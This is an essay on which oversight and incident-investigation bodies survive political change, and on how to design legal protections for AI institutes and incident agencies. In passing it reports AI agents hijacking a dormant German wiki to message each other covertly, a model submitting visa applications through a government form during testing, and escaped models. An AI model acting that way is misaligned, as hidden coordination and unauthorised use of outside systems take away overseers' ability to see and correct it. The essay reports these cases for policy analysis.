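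The EU has received more information. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required this disclosure but might not require the next one. The models involved in July included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, but a company whose escaped model had never been on sale would have a better argument for not reporting a breach.

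In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a second incident report from OpenAI. The company's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to send each other messages in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed the report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* correctly treats the filing date as the main question, because the act requires reporting without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed sets a limit of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but it is unclear which limit, if either, applies to a hijacked wiki where nothing was stolen.

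The AI Office can ask companies for more information, and since August the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete answers. The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which ones affected Europe, and what they had changed since (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It had not announced any fines over the incidents. These follow-up powers are probably more useful than a shorter reporting deadline, because companies usually file a first report before they understand what happened.

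### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation, which also contains the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, because a crash investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. The board cannot write rules or impose fines. It sends recommendations to the department, which must answer within 90 days but can refuse them.

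The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In Lewis's data, agencies with party limits lasted about three times as long as those without them.

Courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in damages suits. Lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings, but not its conclusions about the cause. An airline's engineers can therefore help find the cause without the board's conclusions being used against the airline in court. The board depends on that help, and lets companies join the fact-finding as "parties" if they keep their lawyers out of it. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash for publishing its own account too early, although Tesla said it had left by choice. An agency investigating AI incidents would need a similar arrangement, because a developer's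 engineers are often the only people who can interpret its logs.

By law, the president may dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, Donald Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the Democratic vice chairman, who sued, arguing that the White House had given no such reason. That month, the Supreme Court allowed Trump's dismissals at two other boards with similar protection to stand while those cases continued, so the protection already looked weak.

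In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The next day, Trump suggested that diversity policies at the FAA were to blame. After a year-long investigation, the board put much of the blame on the FAA's placement of a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft. This is good evidence that the board could still criticise the government after losing a member.

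### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress copied much of this design in 1990 for the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants. The board has five members with fixed terms, the same three grounds for dismissal and a similar bar on using its conclusions in damages suits, but no limit on how many members can belong to one party. It had to wait for money and didn't open until 1998.

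Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed abolishing the board, and Congress kept funding it. His second administration tried again in its budget for 2026, and Congress again kept the board open. The administration argued that the board duplicated the work of the environmental and workplace safety regulators and recommended policies it had no power to enforce. But a separate investigator is needed because those two regulators may themselves have overlooked the fault that caused an explosion.

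The board came closer to failing through neglect. From May 2020 until December 2021 it had only one member, and a long backlog of investigations built up. The other seats became empty without any president dismissing a member, because terms ran out or members resigned and nobody replaced them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Of the three, the Cyber Safety Review Board did the work closest to AI. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 to study major hacks. Robert Silvers, who had recommended creating the Disinformation Governance Board, chaired it. Its members, a mix of officials and private experts, served part-time and had no power to compel evidence.

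The board could still criticize companies bluntly. In April 2024 it reported that a series of avoidable mistakes at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email. Its weakness was that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review and had to recuse themselves from some cases.

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, citing misuse of resources. This stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. The hackers had reportedly targeted the phones of Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, so the new administration had good reason to want the findings. Nobody has shown that officials meant to stop this particular investigation. A single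 memo covered every committee, and no statute required them to treat the board separately.

### Events and opinions

Three boards are too few to show whether incident agencies last longer than disinformation units because they study events instead of opinions. It is easier to agree that a plane has crashed than that a post is misleading, and the NTSB's age supports this explanation. But the other two boards also studied events, and one has faced repeated attempts to abolish it, while the other lost all its members in a day. The only board that shut down was also the only one without a statute, which makes the effect of subject matter even harder to isolate.

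An agency's subject probably does affect what opponents can say against it. Critics of the Chemical Safety Board have called it wasteful, but they have had no good grounds to accuse it of censorship. An AI incident agency would have the same advantage if it kept to injuries, break-ins and escapes. It would lose some of that advantage if it also collected cases of biased or misleading answers, a subject that AISI has avoided since 2025. The EU has already given up part of the advantage by including infringements of fundamental rights in its definition, since people often dispute whether a system has infringed someone's rights.

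A simple incident can quickly become political when the company involved has enemies in government. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. Officials processed none of them, and nobody had hacked the department's systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force nevertheless called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that reporting incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. It did not name a penalty.

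Demanding prompt disclosure was reasonable. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic all year, so the company might well think that anything it disclosed would be used against it. Pressure on AI companies comes from both parties. A Republican attorney general in Florida sued OpenAI five months before Bonta, a Democrat, did.

### What companies leave out

Under all four reporting duties, the company is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. It has reasons to decide that the incident doesn't, including the risk of lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, and even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, the state's reporting system probably missed nearly all of the others too.

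A company may also fail to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it. The German wiki, for example, ran for two months. Employees are another possible source of reports, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects as whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

American aviation reduced this problem by having one agency receive reports of mistakes and another punish violations. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA, which enforces aviation rules, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it didn't involve an accident or a crime. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. The Commission says that reporting a serious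 incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This gives companies less reassurance than pilots get from NASA, because the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

Bonta's lawsuit shows the drawback of leaving fact-finding to a prosecutor. He may be right that OpenAI withheld information the public needed. But he was also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, and lawyers for almost any company facing such penalties would advise it to hand over as little as possible. California could keep the power to sue and still have a chance of learning the facts if a separate investigator collected them under rules like the NTSB's.

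In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would widen the reporting duty to cover surprising failures that hurt nobody, and give officials powers to investigate the worst cases. A wider duty would bring in many trivial reports, but a short form takes a company little effort, and officials can raise the threshold once they know which reports are useless.

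### A voluntary programme in Congress, and Britain's missing channel

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would require NIST to set up a voluntary programme for tracking AI vulnerabilities and flaws, Roll Call reported. A flaw is a weakness that may not have hurt anyone yet, such as a reliable jailbreak. Security researchers have long reported ordinary software bugs to shared databases, which let thousands of organisations fix the same problem.

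The programme would help most with publishing trends. It might also collect some reports that companies are reluctant to make, because an outside researcher can describe a flaw without the company's permission. It would do little for the Albany patient, since NIST would have no power to demand the logs. In 2024 NIST fell badly behind in analysing entries in its existing database of software vulnerabilities, so a new programme would need its own staff. The committee approved a similar bill that year, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

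Britain has neither a general duty to report AI incidents nor a voluntary programme of this kind. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Kanishka Narayan's written answer in Hansard described AISI's work with developers, its testing before release and its research on whether models could evade human control. It did not name any channel through which a power company or a hospital could report an incident to AISI. AISI may learn a good deal informally from developers, but developers are not always the first to know about an incident, and a hospital would have no obvious reason to contact AISI, which is a research institute.

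## What separated the bodies that lasted from those that did not

Of the nineteen bodies covered so far, eight still do their assigned work, counting the partly hollowed-out US AI centre. The other eleven have closed or exist mainly on paper.

In the table, "ordinary" oversight means the scrutiny that legislatures, auditors and courts give any public office. A change of government means a change in the party leading the government, including any that came shortly before a closure.

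| Body | Founding instrument | Mandate | Host | Outside oversight | Changes of government | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Disinformation Governance Board | Secretary's charter, 2022 | Foreign and domestic content | Homeland Security | Ordinary | 0 | Closed, 2022 |
| US Global Engagement Center | Executive order, then statute, 2016 | Foreign content and conduct | State Department | Ordinary | 2 | Lapsed, 2024; successor closed, 2025 |
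| CISA misinformation team | Internal decision, 2018 | Foreign and domestic content | Homeland Security | Ordinary | 2 | Staff put on leave, 2025 |
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Director's decision, 2017 | Foreign conduct | FBI | Ordinary | 2 | Closed, 2025 |
| US Foreign Malign Influence Center | Statute, 2019 | Foreign conduct | Intelligence director's office | Yearly report to Congress | 1 | Hollowed out, 2025 |
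| US AI centre | Internal decision, 2023 | AI models | NIST | Ordinary | 1 | Working, partly hollowed out |
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Statute; opened 1967 | Accidents | Independent | Ordinary | 9 | Working |
| US Chemical Safety Board | Statute, 1990; opened 1998 | Accidents | Independent | Ordinary | 5 | Working |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | Major hacks | Homeland Security | Ordinary | 1 | Members dismissed, 2025 |
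| France's Viginum | Decree, 2021 | Foreign conduct | Prime minister's security secretariat | Ethics committee; data regulator consulted | 0 | Growing |
| Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency | Ordinance; opened 2022 | Foreign content and conduct | Separate agency | Ordinary | 1 | Growing |
| Sweden's old psychological defence board | Government decision, 1985 | Enemy propaganda | Separate agency | Ordinary | 3 | Merged into another agency, 2008 |
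| Poland's PiS commission | Statute, 2023 | Polish officials' conduct | Separate commission | Ordinary | 1 | Members dismissed, 2023 |
| Tusk's commission | Prime minister's order, 2024 | Polish officials' conduct | Prime minister | Ordinary | 0 | Closed, 2025 |
| Czech hybrid threats centre | Ministry decision, 2017 | Hybrid threats and disinformation | Interior Ministry | Ordinary | 3 | No announced closure |
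| Czech disinformation commissioner | Government decision, 2022 | Media policy and content | Government Office | Ordinary | 0 | Closed, 2023 |
| Slovak ministry teams | Internal decisions | Mostly content | Several ministries | Ordinary | 1 | Hollowed out from 2023 |
| Britain's online information team | Internal decision, 2019 | Foreign and domestic content | Culture, then technology department | Ordinary | 1 | Kept, but present home unclear |
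| Britain's AISI | Internal decision, 2023 | AI models | Technology department, now apparently Cabinet Office | Ordinary | 1 | Growing |

Four of the bodies never faced a change of government, but the governments that created them still closed three of the four. A hostile successor government is therefore only one of the dangers.

### A statute

Bodies with a statute have lasted about as often as those without one. Two of the five with a statute still operate, as do six of the fourteen without.

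The U.S. Congress allowed the director of national intelligence to terminate the Foreign Malign Influence Center only after 31 December 2028, and only after notifying Congress. Even then, the intelligence agencies would remain responsible for the center's functions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center*. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, instead moved many of the center's responsibilities to two other offices. In 2026 an official from each took charge of coordinating intelligence on threats to the midterms, according to Defense One's *ODNI assigns two to coordinate spy agencies on election security* (2026). The work therefore continued in some form, but that year's public assessment of threats to the United States left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade.

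American presidents must obey the laws that create agencies, but they can set priorities where those laws leave them a choice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* explains. The center's statute left them a lot of choice about staff and money. The Global Engagement Center's statute had an expiry date, and the PiS commission's let any Sejm majority dismiss its members. The two accident investigation boards had better statutes, which gave them independence and fixed terms, and Congress kept funding them.

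Money that Congress has approved can also fail to arrive. In September 2026, two senior Democrats pressed Homeland Security to fund election security work, as Congress had legislated that April, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026).

Lewis found that bodies created by statute were clearly more likely to last, but also warned that "statutory creation is not a sufficient guarantor of policy durability". The nineteen cases support the warning more than the finding. AISI has done well without a statute, but both parties that have governed during its existence wanted it.

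### A foreign-only mandate

Fourteen of the bodies dealt with propaganda, disinformation or foreign influence. Six had a foreign-only mandate, at least in practice. Two of those six still operate, as do two of the other eight.

Limiting a body's mandate to foreign actors is a sound idea. Finabel (2025), a research body for European armies, argues that Sweden has kept its measures against foreign manipulation from affecting its citizens' freedom of expression. Sweden's agency has had fewer disputes over domestic speech than Britain's online information team, which has no published test for whether an actor is foreign.

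But a foreign mandate protects a body only if its partners keep to that mandate and its opponents believe the body does too. The Global Engagement Center weakened this protection by promoting companies that also rated American news sites. The Foreign Malign Influence Center had more trouble convincing its opponents. Its statute defined foreign malign influence as hostile activity by or for foreign governments, yet Gabbard accused it of helping to suppress Americans' speech. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* replies that the center never recommended censoring a source or told people what to believe, and that it publicised Iran's efforts to undermine Trump. If that is right, keeping to its mandate and warning about threats to both parties did not protect the center.

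### Judging behaviour instead of truth

*Designing for Resilience* (Berk, 2025), a paper for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, compares institutions in France, Moldova, Spain and Sweden. Berk writes that regulating content and calling on governments to uphold "truth" have backfired because people suspected surveillance or a threat to basic freedoms. The American board, the CISA team and the Czech commissioner fit this pattern, but the British team flagged posts for their content and survived.

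The FBI task force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center were shut down even though they studied behaviour rather than content. That distinction is also less clear in practice. The FBI investigated covert networks but also forwarded posts that gave the wrong voting times, and one of Viginum's four tests is whether the content is false or misleading.

Four of the five bodies that test technology or investigate accidents still work, compared with four of the other fourteen. The fifth, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lost its members when its department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. This explanation is among the best supported of the six, but mainly for bodies that do not examine speech.

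### Outside oversight from the start

The idea that built-in oversight helps a body last is nearly impossible to test, because hardly any of the bodies had oversight designed for them. Viginum did, but it has not faced a change of government. The Foreign Malign Influence Center had to report to Congress every year and was still shut down.

Oversight also depends on officials responding to lawmakers. In February 2026, Senator Padilla's office (2026) published a letter complaining that Gabbard's office had not acted on a request to brief all senators on foreign threats to elections. A month later, Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reported that Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's top Democrat, had asked Gabbard in a public hearing whether there was any such threat. As a member of the minority, Warner had little power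 to make her restore the center.

Auditors examined the Global Engagement Center thoroughly, but only after the grants that caused the trouble, so opponents could use the findings before the center had fixed the faults. The British team survived with very little scrutiny, which is a reason to doubt that oversight explains survival, though there are other good reasons to want oversight.

Berk proposes a board with members from civil society, universities, industry and government, who would serve staggered terms and report to the legislature. Such a board might have helped the Disinformation Governance Board, whose critics had no independent source to consult. But none of the four institutions Berk describes is shown to have one, so his proposal is untested.

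### Agreement between the parties

Lewis considers agreement between an agency's policies and what politicians want "probably the single most important factor" in how long the agency lasts. Sweden's agency and AISI fit this well, as does the end of the PiS commission, which had no support outside one party.

Testing whether agreement between parties helps a body last requires evidence of that agreement from before the body's fate was known. Inferring the agreement from the body's survival would be circular. Sweden supports the explanation, since its parties had agreed before the 2022 election that psychological defence needed better coordination. The Foreign Malign Influence Center is evidence against it. About a year before Gabbard's cuts, Democrats and Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee said in an open hearing that hostile governments were trying to undermine Americans' confidence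 in elections, and seemed to agree that the government should help defend against this, according to Just Security. By July 2025 the committee had approved a bill to close the center.

Whether a body lasts seems to depend on whether each party expects it to treat them fairly when the other side is in power. Agreement about a threat is not enough. Polish parties agree that Russia is dangerous, but neither side trusted the other's commission.

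A body can also start with too little support. Jankowicz (2019) studied six European efforts and found that some organisations had begun work "without a clear mandate or political will behind them". She called one result the "Band-Aid Effect", in which people treat creating a new body as if it had solved the problem. Three years later, Jankowicz became director of the Disinformation Governance Board, which had the same weaknesses.

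As France's interior minister in 2025, Bruno Retailleau, now the conservative candidate for president, had his staff explore creating a version of Viginum within his ministry, according to Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026). The plan failed, but it suggests he values this kind of work, which is one sign of wider support for it in France. It is less clear that he would leave Viginum where it is, and it would be harder for a unit under the minister who runs the police to look neutral.

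### Distance from the executive

Of the nineteen bodies, three of the five outside ministries and leaders' offices still operate, compared with five of the fourteen inside them. This is consistent with Lewis's larger study, though the difference is based on very few cases.

The PiS commission was separate from ministers but still political, because a parliamentary majority chose all its members. Closeness to ministers can also help a body. AISI has benefited from the attention of two prime ministers, and a separate body might have struggled to get as much money.

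Berk wants a new kind of national institution, with a mandate from parliament and at arm's length from the executive. Most of his own cases are set up differently. France and Spain put their units under the head of government, and Sweden's agency answers to the government through the defence ministry. Moldova's centre, which opened in 2023, does have a mandate from parliament.

Berk would also have the institution look after the whole "information ecosystem", including domestic conditions such as trust in the media. That is a far wider job than Viginum's, and one of the main objections to the Disinformation Governance Board was its wide remit. Berk reduces the risk of the same objection by giving his institution no operational role and making its advice non-binding. Even so, opponents could easily portray an official view of healthy public debate as an attempt to control that debate.

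### Country or design?

Four of the eleven endings came within a seven-month period in 2025, under one American administration, which also closed the Global Engagement Center's successor. Perhaps the design of these bodies hardly mattered, and most of them ended because they happened to be American.

Neither the country nor the party in power can alone explain which bodies lasted. The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all added to the United States' defences, and the second Trump administration then reversed much of that work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* Three of the units began under Trump. Clark and Fifield (2026), in *Inside Trump's Effort to "Take Over" the Midterm Elections*, found that at least 75 nonpartisan career staff had gone in a wider overhaul of federal work on elections. The new political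 appointees included ten people who had helped Trump try to overturn the 2020 result. A better charter would probably not have saved one small team from an overhaul of that size.

Comparing only the American bodies takes the country out of the question. The table shows how many still work.

| | Countered influence or disinformation | Tested technology or investigated accidents and hacks |
|---|---|---|
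| Statute | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| No statute | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

Among these bodies, subject mattered more than legal form. A statute may have helped the accident investigators last, but it did not save either of the US bodies that dealt with foreign influence. Outside the United States, four of the nine bodies that worked on influence or disinformation are still operating, so the subject does not lead to closure everywhere.

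In the Czech Republic, Petr Fiala's government kept the hybrid threats centre but abolished the disinformation commissioner, who had a different job. Overall, survival matched a body's country and subject more closely than it matched whether the body had a statute, a foreign-only mandate or outside oversight. Cross-party trust may matter just as much, but it is harder to measure.

### What nineteen cases can't show

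These numbers depend heavily on a few cases. If Gabbard had left the Foreign Malign Influence Center alone, the success rate for statutes would be three in five instead of two in five, and a statute would look like good protection. The four American closures of 2025 are also not independent of each other, and counting them as one event would cut the number of endings from eleven to eight.

The sample leans towards famous cases. The Disinformation Governance Board is well known because it collapsed, while a unit that has worked quietly in a ministry for ten years may never get press coverage. Small teams that closed quietly are also missing, so it isn't clear whether the sample makes these bodies look more or less fragile than they are.

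Legislators may also be more likely to protect a body when they expect someone to attack it. The bodies with the best legal protection would then tend to have the most determined enemies, and simply counting how many survived would make the protection look less useful than it is.

Most of the surviving bodies have not been seriously tested by a change of government. Viginum has never worked under a president from another party. AISI and Sweden's agency came under new governments that wanted to keep them. Of the eight bodies still working, only the Chemical Safety Board is known to have outlasted an administration that formally proposed abolishing it.

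Comparative research doesn't fill the gap, because it mostly covers what states do and how well they do it, not how long their institutions last. Hybrid CoE's *Effective state practices against disinformation* (2021), from a Helsinki centre on hybrid threats, covered Britain and France just as Viginum was starting. Hanzelka and Pavlikova (2021) built a framework for comparing European countermeasures, focusing on elections. Berk's four institutions all still existed when he wrote, and only Sweden's had faced a change of governing party. He presents them only as examples and warns that practices rarely transfer well between countries unless they are technical or procedural. Because he studied only surviving institutions, his work can't show whether the bodies that closed had the same features.

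### Should these bodies last?

A body can last without being good. The PiS commission's statute is still in force in Poland, and the country would be safer if it had been easier to repeal.

Some people think the American closures were right for a similar reason. They think officials should not have passed Americans' lawful posts to companies that could remove them, or promoted firms that rated American newspapers. They argue that new internal rules would not be enough, since the officials who broke trust would be applying them and the next administration could drop them. Closing a unit, in their view, also discourages other officials from trying the same thing. ODNI also cited waste, describing itself as bloated.

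The complaints about overreach were partly true. Even Berk, who wants more institutions of this kind, warns that treating information as a security problem can sometimes lead towards authoritarian measures.

A government can correct a body without abolishing it. CISA had stopped forwarding election posts, the practice that had caused most of the anger, more than two years before the Trump administration removed the team. The Cipher Brief accepted that parts of Gabbard's reorganisation had value but argued that gutting the work on foreign influence did not. The U.S. Congress used a milder remedy for political bias elsewhere. Its defence act of December 2025 required five intelligence organisations, including the FBI's intelligence directorate, to survey their analysts every year for two years about political bias in their work. Gabbard could have used a similar survey to test her charge against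 the center before she dispersed its staff.

A weakness of correction is that it relies on people who may not want to find a problem. It works best when an outsider checks the result, but few of these bodies had an outsider to do this.

A reasonable way to decide whether to reform or close a body is to ask whether it would still have useful work without the practice people object to. The CISA team would have, because it could have published accurate voting information without contacting platforms. The Global Engagement Center could have helped foreign governments without promoting rating firms. The PiS commission would not have had enough useful work left, since its main job was judging the government's opponents. The Disinformation Governance Board is a less clear case because it had useful safeguards to write, but closing it destroyed little expertise.

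Closing a good body is also harder to undo than keeping a flawed one. A government can reform a flawed body the next year, although people may have lost some freedom in the meantime. If it closes a good one, it loses the staff and contacts, and Sweden needed more than three years to set up a replacement. In doubtful cases, this favours reform over closure, except for a body that can punish people or remove their posts before a court has looked at the evidence.

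## Legal and practical provisions for AI institutes and incident agencies

Even a popular AI institute needs legal protection for the years when its support runs out. It can lose its independence to a government that dislikes it, to a friendly government that wants good news, or to the companies it examines. No single provision protects against all three threats, and every provision has drawbacks.

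| Provision | Threat it answers best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties in a statute | Officials quietly moving staff and work elsewhere | Wording goes out of date |
| Multi-year or fee funding | Budget fights and deliberate delay | Fees can tie the agency to the payers |
| Fixed terms | A new government replacing the leaders at once | A poor leader also stays |
| Party-balanced board | Control by one party | Deadlock and empty seats |
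| Duty to publish | Officials suppressing findings | Companies may volunteer less |
| Outside audit | Bias, waste and unfounded accusations | Opponents can use the findings |
| Sunset clause with default renewal | Closure because the legislature did nothing | A useless agency can linger |
| Splitting functions | One takeover capturing everything | Duplication and gaps |

### Duties and money

A statute protects an agency best when it requires specific acts. If the law requires an institute to "assess the risks of advanced AI", a hostile director can comply by assigning two people to the job. A court could more easily enforce a specific duty, such as opening an investigation within ten days of any death. But specific wording goes out of date faster. The California and New York laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and companies may soon train dangerous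 models with less. Congress could set the duty in law and let NIST adjust the threshold each year.

Funding that lasts several years, such as a five-year appropriation, protects an agency from officials who try to withhold money until it expires. In August 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that much of it would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of the aid.

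Multi-year funding gives an agency much less protection against Congress itself. Congress used to fund public broadcasting two years ahead to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion of that money, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting began closing within weeks.

Some agencies avoid yearly appropriations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. This protected the bureau from Congress, but its own head could still decline to request the money, as acting director Russell Vought did with the next instalment in February 2025.

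Fees from companies can make an agency dependent on the industry it oversees. Drug makers' fees cover well over half of what the US Food and Drug Administration spends on human medicines, and the industry negotiates the agency's performance targets every five years. An AI institute funded by fees from about five companies would be more exposed to their influence. It would be safer to send the fees to the Treasury and have Congress appropriate a fixed sum regardless of how much the companies paid.

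Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that the US AI centre's $15 million in funding is too small to assess models systematically, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants at least $84 million a year. A cheaper improvement would be to let the centre send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does. Lewis found that agencies outside normal White House budget review lasted much longer, though that doesn't prove the budget rule was the cause.

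### Publication and audit

In June 2026 White House officials stopped the US AI centre's public reports by issuing an instruction. If a statute had set a deadline for each report, the officials would have had to break the law openly or ask Congress to change it. Someone must also be able to sue to enforce the deadline. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that voters could sue for information the law entitled them to, but later decisions have made such cases harder. A statute could give a lawsuit a better chance of success by giving hospitals, power companies and other likely victims a right to the reports.

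Some details have to stay secret and are usually redacted, but then someone has to check the redactions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, makes this point about company reports, where exceptions for security and trade secrets are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan suggests filing a full confidential version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. The same rule would suit an institute's own reports, with an outside auditor reading the full text.

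In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a better auditor than one inside the executive branch because it works for Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so an executive branch auditor offers little protection against a hostile president. The GAO should start early, because the Global Engagement Center's auditors arrived after the disputed grants had been made. It should also examine the cases an agency decided not to pursue, since nobody else will see them.

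### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Congress's standard way to protect an agency from a hostile president used to be removal protection, which let the president dismiss a board member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Until June 2026, this protection rested on a case about William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 without giving any of these reasons, and after Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

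The Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents could dismiss executive officials as they wished. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it made an exception for the FTC because it considered the commission's work mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress then relied on the exception for dozens of boards.

The Court began doubting the exception in 1988, when it said that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it refused to extend the exception to an agency with a single director. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court accepted removal protection only for expert boards without substantial executive power and for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no say over policy.

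Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, saying only that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it. The opinion identifies three executive powers at the FTC: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing on behalf of the United States. Roberts also argued that independent agencies don't escape politics, because they come to depend on Congress instead. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress defunded in 1995, illustrates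 this dependence. But the argument is less persuasive for an agency whose job is to report on mistakes the president's own officials may have made.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and left lower courts to deal with the "chaos". She also asked why central bankers should be an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which no AI agency could claim.

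### What a new American agency can still have

An AI regulator that wrote binding rules, fined companies or sued them would now almost certainly answer to the president. An agency that only investigates and reports has a better chance of being independent. The majority cited an earlier case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, which distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" and suggested that investigative powers might only help Congress legislate. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", HR Dive reported.

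The boundary is unclear. The Court also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and forcing an AI company to hand over its logs might qualify. Even the NTSB may exercise executive power, because although it mostly investigates, it also hears appeals from pilots who lose their licences, which looks like deciding cases in-house. That probably weakens the lawsuit of Alvin Brown, the board member Trump dismissed in 2025.

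Drafters also have to plan for the Supreme Court striking down the agency's removal protection. When the Court finds such protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the law in place. An agency that Congress made powerful because it would be independent could then keep all its powers after losing that independence. Drafters could include a clause that ends the agency's power to demand evidence if its removal protection is struck down.

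The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that don't depend on removal protection. Congress can require Senate consent for more posts, set procedures agencies must follow, require a minimum number of members before a board can act, or require a supermajority vote. On a party-balanced board, a supermajority rule means at least one member from the other party has to agree.

Rules that require a minimum number of votes can stop an agency from acting. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to make decisions. In early 2025 Trump dismissed one member and two others left, and by May the commission had too few members to make decisions. For a body that mainly produces reports, Congress should allow reports to be released without a vote and require a supermajority to withhold one.

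Fixed terms remain lawful, though the president can cut them short. The FTC case exposed a gap in party limits. The law allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party, but it doesn't require the president to fill the other seats. After the dismissals, the commission had only Republicans.

Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. Parliament could protect AISI's directors the same way with a page or two of legislation.

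### Renewal and separation

The Global Engagement Center closed because its sunset clause required Congress to renew it and Congress didn't. Under default renewal, an outside panel reports by a set review date, and the agency continues unless the legislature votes to end it. This suits an agency that publishes findings, but it would be a bad rule for one that can punish people. The powers of Poland's PiS commission, for example, should have expired quickly unless a new parliament voted to renew them, preferably with support from both sides.

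Splitting functions among agencies limits the damage if one is taken over. Congress could leave testing with the US AI centre, give investigations to a separate board, and send confidential reports of near misses to a third body with no power to punish. Companies would then have less reason to hide mistakes, and a president who silenced the testers would not also control the investigators. But few people can analyse a frontier model in depth, and three agencies would compete for them. In Moe's account of workplace safety law, dividing functions also gave employers several places to fight the same rule. Two bodies may be enough at first.

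### How companies can capture an AI agency

AISI and the US AI centre test most unreleased models only because companies let them. A legal duty to hand over models would make them less dependent on companies' consent, if they had the staff to test the models. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the US AI centre to evaluate models before release, but the centre could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only in proportion to the centre's capacity. If the centre were understaffed, a company might wait for the deadline to pass and then release its model.

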